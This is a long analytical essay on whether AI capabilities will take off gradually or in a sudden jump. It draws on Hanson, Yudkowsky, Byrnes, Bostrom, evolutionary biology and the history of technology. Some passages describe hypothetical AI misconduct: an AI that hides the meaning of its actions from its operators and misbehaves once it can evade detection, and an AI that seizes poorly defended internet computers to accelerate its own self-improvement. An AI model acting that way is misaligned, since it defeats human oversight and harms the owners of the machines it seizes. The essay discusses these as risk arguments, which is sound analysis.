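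He also suggested a way to test whether machine learning is unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if it were, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same lognormal curve in most disciplines (the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve). Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this measure.

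Citations are still spread very unevenly on such a curve. With a plausible standard deviation of 1.1 in the natural logarithm, the top tenth of papers would receive about 43 per cent of all citations and the bottom half about 14 per cent. But the most-cited of 10,000 papers would receive only about a third of one per cent of the total, so no single team could get far ahead by writing it.

Citations are a poor measure of what a discovery enables, however. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and that none alone added to the maximum yield, though together they raised it from zero to about 20 kilotons. Hanson conceded that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would produce the same curve however lumpy its progress was, but he thought this unlikely.

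Yudkowsky's 2021 reply included a more awkward case for Hanson's view, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He conceded that one could probably find precedents for its many parts scattered around the field, but he thought only DeepMind knew how to combine them all in one place. If that is right, a project can pull ahead even though each innovation is small. Hanson's argument then depends on rivals catching up quickly. The LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him as saying that recent machine learning systems are relatively close to each other in ability.

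### Sharing the gains

Hanson makes the historical argument for this in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008). He counts four occasions on which a faster kind of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From these he infers that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. But the pioneers' advantage over others has shrunk with each transition. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else.

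Hanson gives three reasons for the trend. The economy now doubles in fewer human generations than it used to, so pioneers have less time to outbreed the rest. Information also leaks more easily, as he told Yudkowsky later that year, so an innovation can spread without its owners displacing everyone else. And competitors who depend on one another's goods find it harder to displace each other.

Software undermines the reason about generations. If a program takes a minute to copy, its owner could make thousands of rounds of copies within a single monthly doubling. Hanson partly acknowledges this problem by calling the reason sensitive to changes in generation times. The reason about leaks is also less secure because, as one reader objected, other people can see how a farm or factory works, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own server. And four transitions are a very small sample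 to extrapolate from.

Trade might spread the gains even if copying doesn't. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's prediction that advanced AI will consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. One service might write software and another test it, and learning a task would be a separate service from performing it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole problem usually beats one built from separate parts, so a single general agent would eventually outperform the collection of services.

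This reminded Hanson of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have since found that a firm tends to keep work in-house when it needs tight coordination and when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient, and Hanson sees no reason for AI to be an exception. Shah has been closer to the truth about the machines, since a single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. But several competing companies sell such models, so combining tasks in one model has not so far led to a monopoly.

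### Adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change than either Christiano or Hanson does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, which is the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

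Yudkowsky agreed with much of this in 2021. He expected regulation, corporate inertia and bureaucracy to keep AI from having much effect on the economy, so he thought there would be no four-year doubling of economic output to serve as a warning. Superb translation software, for instance, would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He disagreed about what happens once an AI becomes capable enough to act without anybody's approval. Hospitals and banks can take twenty years to adopt a tool, but their caution offers no protection against a system that doesn't wait for them. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about the economic effects of AI that people control, but little evidence about whether they will keep control.

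### Continuity as a working assumption

Google DeepMind has built a version of gradualism into its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose lead author is Shah, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly smoothly. The paper supports this assumption with general arguments like Christiano's and with the record of past progress. The assumption still allows for rapid change in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and capabilities with them.

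The assumption that progress will be gradual matters because, if it holds, researchers can test safeguards on existing models and correct them as the models improve. After a large jump, they would have to rely on methods they had tried only on much weaker systems.

In his 2021 replies, Yudkowsky suggested a way the plan could fail without any such jump. He imagined an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It expects to be caught, so it does nothing wrong, and the operators are pleased with it. A slightly better AI can hide everything, so it misbehaves. The difference in ability is small and might fit the trend exactly, but tests of the weaker system would have given no indication of how the stronger one would behave.

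## The case for a fast takeoff in one place

Yudkowsky's imagined AI becomes dangerous because a small gain in ability has a large effect, and the case he made for a sudden takeoff in 2008 rests on the same idea. He did not claim that somebody would stumble on a complete artificial mind, which is the kind of leap that Fisher's and Dawkins's arguments make so improbable. He claimed that modest steps can add up to what looks like a jump, and he listed ways this could happen: cascades, cycles, insight and recursion. (There was a fifth, "magic", meaning that a mind smarter than any human will find shortcuts nobody can foresee. It might also meet obstacles nobody can foresee, so this one doesn't add much.)

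### Cascades, cycles and insight

A cascade is a series of improvements in which each makes the next easier to reach. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives farming as a historical example. Farmers stayed in one place and harvested every year, so they could trade regularly. Regular trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their lives thinking about one subject. Yudkowsky guesses that human intelligence arose similarly, and that the ability to predict other apes led by stages to language and politics, though he admits that the fossils don't show the order of events. Natural selection need not have sped up for intelligence to rise quickly, since the same amount of selection could have produced larger gains.

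Gradualists can accept cascades, because every step is small, but they can then no longer assume that the next stretch of progress will resemble the last. However, Yudkowsky himself thinks it is very hard to predict what will cascade, and the rise of humans is only one case.

In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further atoms split by the neutrons from one splitting atom. If k is 0.9994, each splitting sets off a chain of about 1,700 more on average before the chain dies out. Fermi's team reached 1.0006, at which the reaction sustained itself, and its intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

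A cycle that feeds itself can still be slow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and that Fermi's reaction needed these late neutrons to keep going. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as in the actual reaction with the same k. The speed of a cycle therefore depends as much on the time each round takes as on the return from it.

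One reader of the 2008 post noticed that the story could also support Hanson. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Yudkowsky accepts that the analogy is inexact. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round of self-improvement needs a new idea.

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive. A person who understands addition doesn't need these special cases. Evolution's nearest equivalent to an insight may be the ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells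 and could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it evolved.

An insight can give one team a large advantage over teams that lack it, but the same insight can't produce that gain twice. Nobody can reuse Newton's insight to make calculus twice as powerful, for example. An insight could therefore explain a single jump in AI, but a runaway process would need something that keeps producing new ones.

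### Changing what does the improving

Yudkowsky's candidate for the cause of a sudden jump is recursion, in which a process of improvement also improves itself. He begins *Recursion, Magic* (2008) with two cases where recursion produced little improvement. One is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and that a programmer could run on itself. Suppose this makes it 20 per cent faster, and it uses the time saved to find more savings. After the next round it is 24 per cent faster than the original, then 24.8 per cent, and it never gets past 25 per cent.

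The other case is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules.

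Yudkowsky concludes that EURISKO lacked insight, because its changes either were blind or followed simple procedures. He expects the real explosion to begin when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. His diagnosis is reasonable, but both of the actual examples of recursion he discusses petered out.

He expects something different next time because evolution improved brains, and brains built up knowledge, but that knowledge was never used to redesign brains. Farmers, scribes and physicists all worked with much the same brain. As he put it in *True Sources of Disagreement*, "we never pry open the black box and scale the brain bigger". An AI could do that to itself. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic dismisses the first brains because they can't make anything without ribosomes, and sees no reason to worry for the hundred million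 years it will take them to evolve a way to do so.

*Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares the closed loop to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5 per cent a year, £100 earns £250 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest, and about £1,047 if the owner reinvests it. Human progress has been roughly exponential with brains that stayed the same. If the brains improved too, Yudkowsky argues, progress should either die away or become much steeper. A smooth takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thinks unlikely.

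A reader objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't show whether growth will be slow or fast. That is correct for compound interest, but Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that the rate will rise as the AI improves.

Hanson replied with a mock business plan. Its promoters study many models of demand and find that the company loses a million dollars in half of them and earns billions in the other half, so they call it a great investment. But very few companies grow like that, however many models allow it. Hanson added that economies are already full of feedback loops. For example, better transport lets people specialise, and some of them specialise in improving transport. Yudkowsky answered that in a recursive process the final output changes the design of whatever is doing the improving. Better transport changes how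 an economy is organised, as Hanson said, but it doesn't make the people in it cleverer. The two never agreed on how much that difference should matter.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned this into an open research problem, asking how large the returns are when an AI uses its thinking to get better at thinking, and whether they last. He sketched three possible answers.

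The returns might shrink so fast that the process stalls. In many computing problems, each further gain takes several times as much work as the last. If the return on a million units of work is the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6, then reinvesting those 6 units raises the return to about 6.000003. Engineers could then build an artificial John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians, and find that it wasn't worth the electricity. Alternatively, growth might follow roughly the same pattern as in today's economies, but with a shorter doubling time, because no single AI contributes much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes a view like this to Hanson.

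Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in the human line, which suggests that the returns on better brains don't fall sharply. An AI could also rewrite its software, or rent or steal more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Bostrom put the same question into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

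rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effective effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. Suppose outsiders always supply 10 units of effort, and the system supplies a number of units equal to its own ability. With a recalcitrance of 10, the outsiders alone would raise the system's ability by one point a year.

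| System's ability | System's share of the effort | Yearly gain if recalcitrance stays at 10 | Yearly gain if recalcitrance equals ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 91% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 101 | 1.01 |

The system reaches Bostrom's crossover at an ability of 10, after which it contributes most of the effort to improve itself. By the time its ability is 1,000, doubling the outsiders' efforts would speed up its improvement by only 1 per cent. The takeoff still need not be fast, because its speed also depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays at 10, ability eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year and doubles every seven years. If recalcitrance were 0.1, ability would double every 25 days. And if recalcitrance rises in step with ability, even a system that contributes 99 per cent of the effort improves barely faster than the outsiders could have improved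 it at the start.

Both sides can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about how fast a takeoff would be. Nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance in advance, and afterward we can only infer it from how fast progress went.

### Why the gains might stay in one place

The argument so far is consistent with the same explosion happening in fifty laboratories. Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting it in only one is that an AI could use its own discoveries quickly. A carmaker that thinks of a better engine has to retool a factory, but a program that finds a better version of itself could start running it immediately. If each round of improvement takes an hour, a rival one week behind is 168 rounds behind.

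The leader might also take over existing hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting computers legally. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the larger base. Yudkowsky also thought that existing computers were far ahead of the theory of how to use them for thinking, since a processor performs billions of steps a second and a neuron fires about a hundred times. On this view, the later the missing theory is found, the more hardware there will be to run it on.

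He doubts that a crowd of smaller minds could keep up. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's work. A thousand scientists who exchange papers would be at a similar disadvantage to one mind that has read all the papers and can connect them directly.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky added that rivals would have trouble using one another's improvements. Even two AIs running identical code would each form their own internal concept of an apple when they first saw one. Everything they later learned about apples would build on that concept, so neither could simply hand its knowledge to the other. The problem would be worse if their designs differed. Programmers in 2008 could obtain raw data for a new AI, such as records of chess games, but they could not buy ready-made understanding and add it to the system. An AI could sell general ideas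 about algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be under way by the time its customers were sophisticated enough to use them.

Some people accept the intelligence explosion but reject the idea that it would happen in one place. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) says the explosion would start when a sufficiently well-qualified AI begins working at an AI laboratory. But he thinks a lone inventor is very unlikely to build such an AI first, and he doubts that even a team could keep such a long project secret. He adds that if the first such AI needs a supercomputer, people might build hundreds more within a couple of years, but probably not a million.

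### What large-scale training has not borne out

Several of these expectations fit badly with how AI has developed since. One of Yudkowsky's readers predicted in 2008 that a working AI would have a fairly small, already well-optimised program, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connection strengths. Language models fit this description. Their makers improve them mainly through training runs that can last months, so a model can't install a better version of itself in an hour. The rounds of improvement have been long, as in Fermi's reactor, where delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction.

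Yudkowsky also suspected that a midsize computer cluster would be enough for high-grade thinking at well above human speed. Instead, leading laboratories train on the largest clusters they can afford, which leaves much less spare hardware to take over. If a project that already used a tenth of all suitable chips seized the rest, its computing power would grow tenfold. In Yudkowsky's example, 10,000 times the hardware gives ten times the speed. At that rate, the project would run about 1.8 times as fast, which would reduce the fifty years to 28.

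The barrier between rival designs has also turned out lower. Most leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers can also download a trained model and adapt it, which is close to buying ready-made understanding. Competitors can therefore copy the method or take the whole model, although Yudkowsky was right that a piece of one network seldom works inside another. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the Berkeley research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the computing needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Even at the lower figure, a follower could match last year's leader with about 6 per cent of the computing.

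No developer has moved far ahead of the others, either. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the record on Epoch AI's combined index of AI ability rose from about 145 to 159, in steps of less than three points each. Google DeepMind held the record first, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind again, then OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, but it did not lead on software engineering.

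In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" if an AI using huge amounts of hardware rose fairly smoothly to average human ability through researchers' work rather than its own. He thought this less likely than an explosion, but it is a good description of how language models developed. He was more confident that such an AI would not keep improving smoothly past the cleverest humans without coming to understand its own workings. That prediction is harder to judge, because models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and they now do part of the research themselves.

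One detail of his 2013 scenario has also dated. He imagined an AI that improves itself until it can predict the shapes of proteins, then uses proteins to build molecular machines. DeepMind solved much of the protein prediction problem with AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that could not redesign itself.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that language models improve fairly smoothly, but thinks this reveals little about what comes next. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that some small group will eventually find a different method that works more like the brain.

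Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this same design, unmodified. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody yet understands.

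Byrnes expects that a human-level AI of this kind would run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could train it from scratch with a thousandth of the computing that went into the best language model of 2022. Once the method is clearly relevant to general intelligence, he expects reaching superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research over 0 to 2 years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away.

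The final stretch would be short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they became useful early. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, and few people would notice it until it could do something language models couldn't. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Getting it to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

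In Bostrom's terms, *AI 2027* describes a world where recalcitrance is high and rising, but optimisation power rises even faster and overcomes it. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right method, so his case for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In his view, an AI with enough general competence to do excellent AI research would already be formidable at everything else, and he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on the research.

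Christiano might reply that speed, copying and larger scale could compensate for a weaker method, so useful systems would appear before anyone found a better one. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs some ingredient that is slow to improve, and he can't think of one that would hold back a brain-like AI once it started to look impressive.

One of his readers objected that if each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections corresponds to one stored number, the model would fill the memory of thousands of gaming cards. Another pointed out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer but no better, which suggests that scale matters more than a secret algorithm. In support of his case, a reader estimated that as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many groups could afford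 to experiment at that price.

The history of language models offers little support for the idea of a breakthrough on cheap hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Their summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the improvement to innovations whose benefits grow as training runs get larger, so a small group with little hardware would have missed most of it.

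Byrnes replied in a July 2026 note that these gains come from language models' dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like AI would not share. If he is right, the study doesn't count against his scenario. But the scenario then depends almost entirely on the cortex, and nobody knows whether a computer could run the cortex's method with little computing power.

Byrnes also had to explain why, if a simple method exists, a rich industry hasn't found it. He answered that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find, and that people could have put wheels on suitcases many years before they did. He conceded that such late breakthroughs are rather rare where the potential profits are extreme. Byrnes also argued that language models are naturally limited to existing human knowledge. One reader doubted this, because developers can also train a model by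 rewarding answers that a computer can check, even if no human has found them first.

### Thresholds and missing pieces

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend a looser version of the idea in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They grant that AI progress looks incremental on some measures, but argue that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, as when a reactor's k rises slowly past 1. They think the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that intelligence has at least one such threshold.

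Proponents of a fast takeoff don't claim to know where the next jump will come from. AI may lack good long-term memory, or the ability to keep learning after training, and everything might suddenly work together once a laboratory adds the missing piece. There could be a dozen such pieces, and the first laboratory to find the last one might pull ahead of the others.

But their own figures give some reason for doubt. They note that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years (partly on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4). That growth equals five fourfold increases in a row, and none of them put one laboratory permanently ahead. If there is a threshold ahead, AI probably needs something other than size to cross it. The argument shows that a record of smooth progress can't rule out a jump, but it gives no way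 to estimate how likely one is.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a fast takeoff "decently likely" but say their main warning doesn't depend on it, because they expect AI that surpasses humans slowly to be just as deadly. They treat thresholds mainly as a reason to act early. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to form a visible colony, but only a few more hours to cover the dish.

### What a gradualist has to deny

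To reject a fast takeoff, a gradualist has to hold that improvement gets harder about as quickly as AI gets better at it, or that slow steps such as training runs, experiments and building chip factories will keep each round of improvement long. To reject a jump, the gradualist has to hold that no single undiscovered method or missing piece holds back a large part of AI's potential. Neither claim implies that power will be spread out. The gradualist also has to show that rivals can copy or match a leader's gains before the leader has compounded them, which has been true of language models so far. Hanson accepts a very fast takeoff and relies on this last claim.

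A critic of Byrnes has to deny that there is a brain-like method that needs little compute, or argue that its value would become clear early enough for others to catch up. Showing that self-improvement is weak doesn't rebut his argument, because he doesn't rely on it.

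## Do complex abilities ever arrive in one large step?

Biologists have studied several cases in which complex features seem to have appeared suddenly, and usually most of the parts already existed. Similarly, if a laboratory added one missing piece to an AI system and that made everything work together, the system's ability would jump even though most of the system was already in place. The saltation objection is about the chance of a complex new design appearing all at once, so it doesn't apply to such a jump.

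### Large steps in biology

Snakes are one biological counterpart to Dawkins's stretched DC-8, the airliner that gained length but little new design, and he uses them as an example in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Some snakes have more than 300 vertebrae, far more than their lizard-like ancestors had. No animal can have half a vertebra, so at some point a snake must have hatched with at least one more than its parents had. Each vertebra comes with muscles, nerves and blood vessels, but adding one takes little new design because a snake embryo already has a procedure for building a vertebra and only needs to run it once more.

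Genes can repeat in the same way. An error in copying DNA sometimes leaves an animal with two copies of a gene, and while one copy keeps doing the old job, the other can change without much harm. People can tell red from green because an ancestor of today's apes and Old World monkeys acquired a second copy of a gene for a light-sensitive pigment, and small mutations tuned the two copies to different colours. Early in the history of vertebrates, errors duplicated the entire genome. These duplications changed the DNA enormously but need not have changed the animal much at first, and in Fisher's model the size of a step depends only on its effect on the animal.

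The origin of complex cells is a harder case for gradualists. Animals, plants and fungi all have cells with mitochondria, small compartments that release energy from food. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, and genetic evidence later convinced nearly everyone. Perhaps two billion years ago, one of these bacteria came to live inside another microbe, and the host gained a complete energy system that its ancestors had never evolved.

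The bacterium's ancestors had evolved this ability gradually, though, so the merger joined two things that already worked. It also needed a great deal of adjustment afterwards. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes of their own and depend on more than a thousand in the cell's nucleus. As far as anyone knows, a merger has produced mitochondria only once.

Still, a gradualist can't rule out something similar in AI. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a method of exploring possible moves that Go programs had used for about ten years. If two mature technologies fit together unexpectedly well, the combination may be far better than either alone, even though people will have already seen both parts.

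In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed *punctuated equilibrium*, the theory that most species stay nearly the same for millions of years and that most change happens in comparatively short periods when new species split off. People sometimes cite it as evidence that evolution leaps, but these short periods last thousands of years. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins imagined a mouse-sized, 40-gram animal whose descendants reach the weight of an elephant, six tonnes, in 12,000 generations. At five years per generation this takes 60,000 years, brief enough that the fossil record might show a mouse followed directly by an elephant. Yet the animals grow by only about 0.1 per cent per generation, too little for anybody alive at the time to notice.

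Outsiders see AI progress in a similar way, because laboratories release finished models and keep most intermediate versions private. A jump between two releases therefore doesn't mean there was one inside the laboratory.

### Watching a complex ability evolve

Fossils rarely show which mutations happened in which order, but computer experiments can record every mutation. In the program Avida, "digital organisms" evolve and compete for memory and processor time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that each organism is a sequence of instructions that copies itself, and that a copying error replaces an instruction with a random one.

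In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave extra processor time to digital organisms that could perform logical operations. The hardest operation was EQU ("equals"), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. A later study with the same software, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, describes the experiment as a test of what selection for intermediate steps contributes.

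In 50 populations, the researchers rewarded eight simpler operations as well as EQU, and 23 of these populations evolved EQU. In another 50, they rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. An organism in the second group would have gained nothing from having nine tenths of what EQU requires.

The experiment also showed how a gradual process can look sudden. The first organisms that could perform EQU differed by only one or two mutations from parents that couldn't. Anyone who had tested for EQU alone would have seen no progress and then the complete ability. But the final mutation worked only because of many earlier ones. When the researchers stopped rewarding particular simpler operations, EQU could still evolve by other routes, so no single intermediate step was essential.

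Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared, which counts against the strictest form of gradualism, in which every step must be useful or at least harmless. The researchers had also chosen which operations to reward. Their result supports the claim that complex abilities need useful intermediate steps, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the intermediate steps towards powerful AI will be useful.

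Lenski's laboratory has seen something similar in living bacteria. Since 1988 it has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which the species normally can't absorb when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to live on the citrate and became several times denser. The other eleven populations also had citrate available but had not evolved the ability to use it.

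The laboratory had frozen samples, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) could restart evolution from different points in that population's past. Some of the restarted populations evolved the ability to use citrate again, but only those started from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made the ability easier to evolve. The laboratory later found that the decisive mutation was a duplication that placed a copy of an existing transporter gene beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The bacteria grew poorly on citrate at first, but further mutations, including more copies of the same stretch of DNA, improved their growth.

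So the new ability depended on earlier changes, one rearrangement of existing parts, and later refinement. But when Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) put *E. coli* in conditions that favoured citrate use much more strongly, within 12 to 100 generations they obtained 46 separate strains that could use it. A trend from a period with little pressure towards an ability, such as the long wait in the earlier experiment, is therefore a poor guide to how fast the ability will arrive once the pressure increases.

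### What designers can do that evolution can't

A company can keep a useless part because it expects the part to be valuable later, but evolution can't preserve a part for its future value. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, ran one on a test bench in 1937, and first saw one power an aircraft in 1941. For those eleven years his engine was no use for flying, and propellers powered aircraft instead. An animal lineage that had to turn a propeller into a jet through small changes, and still be able to fly after each one, would probably never have succeeded.

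Designers can also make several changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs two mutations, each of which is harmful alone and occurs once in a million births. Both will occur in the same newborn once in a trillion births. A programmer who knows what two such changes are for can make both in an afternoon.

This freedom is of limited value because designers make mistakes. If an engineer makes 20 untested changes at once and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is only 12 per cent. By testing each change separately and redoing the failures, the engineer needs about 22 attempts on average and learns which changes failed. Engineers therefore tend to work in small steps even when they could take large ones.

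Copying can also produce a large step. Bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated species, though animals seldom can. An AI laboratory can adopt a rival's published method within weeks, which lets a follower catch up with the leader in one jump. Copying doesn't take the leader any further unless the leader finds something useful in another field.

Evolution requires every intermediate form to survive on its own merits, but designers don't face that constraint. Arguments about the evolution of eyes or wings therefore can't establish how large designers' steps will be. The evidence has to come from what designers have built.

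### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. It found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. So large leaps in technology do happen, and some of these devices were far more complicated than anything they replaced.

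Several of the ten jumps came from building something very big. The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) was far larger than any earlier ship, and the George Washington Bridge (1931) had a main span almost twice as long as the previous record. Like the stretched DC-8, these were larger versions of things that already existed. Other jumps came from new physics. In 1987, for example, physicists discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, up from a record of about 35 shortly before.

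Thresholds explain some of the others. Aeroplanes were faster than ships for years before 1919, but until then none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one did, the record for the fastest crossing jumped, although aircraft speed and range had been improving all along. Similarly, an AI system might work much faster than people for years without being reliable enough to finish a certain job alone. Once it became reliable enough, the speed of that job would jump too.

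AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses this possibility using the example of self-driving cars. By the time the cars are safe enough for every road, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when they arrive. AI Impacts answers that one kind of process often replaces another, so if these replacements regularly caused large jumps, the record would contain more of them. New technology can also usually help people with part of a job before it takes over the whole job.

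Most of the ten jumps were also in a single feature rather than in the technology's overall value to people. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 40 kilometres high, far above any earlier projectile, but it did more to frighten Parisians than to help Germany win. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, though it did lay the transatlantic cable of 1866. Doing extremely well on one measure is easier if you accept doing badly on the rest. This supports Christiano's expectation that abrupt gains in broad usefulness will be rarer than abrupt gains on a particular test. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, if their destructive power mattered more than their cost.

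AI Impacts chose trends in which it hoped to find jumps, so its ten events in 38 trends do not show that a quarter of technologies jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without this selection and still arrived at 24 per cent. When researchers discussed his figure in 2021, Rohin Shah thought the chance for AI might be as low as 5 per cent. He argued that AI has no equivalent of the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and that after sixty years of research the easy discoveries may be gone. A jump near human level is also much less likely than a jump at some point. If a technology has a 24 per cent chance of one jump in sixty years, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time, the chance that it falls within a given five years is only 2 per cent.

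That calculation assumes that nothing special happens near human level, which people who expect a fast takeoff deny. The base rate supports starting with a low probability, but it doesn't answer their arguments for a higher one. AI Impacts considered one such argument, that general intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, and replied that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps. It found this argument and the others unconvincing, but called the question open.

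### Sudden abilities in trained networks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion did far better.

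Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all n digits are right. If the digits are independent, the model's score is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per digit | Score when the answer has 5 digits | Score when it has 20 digits |
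|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

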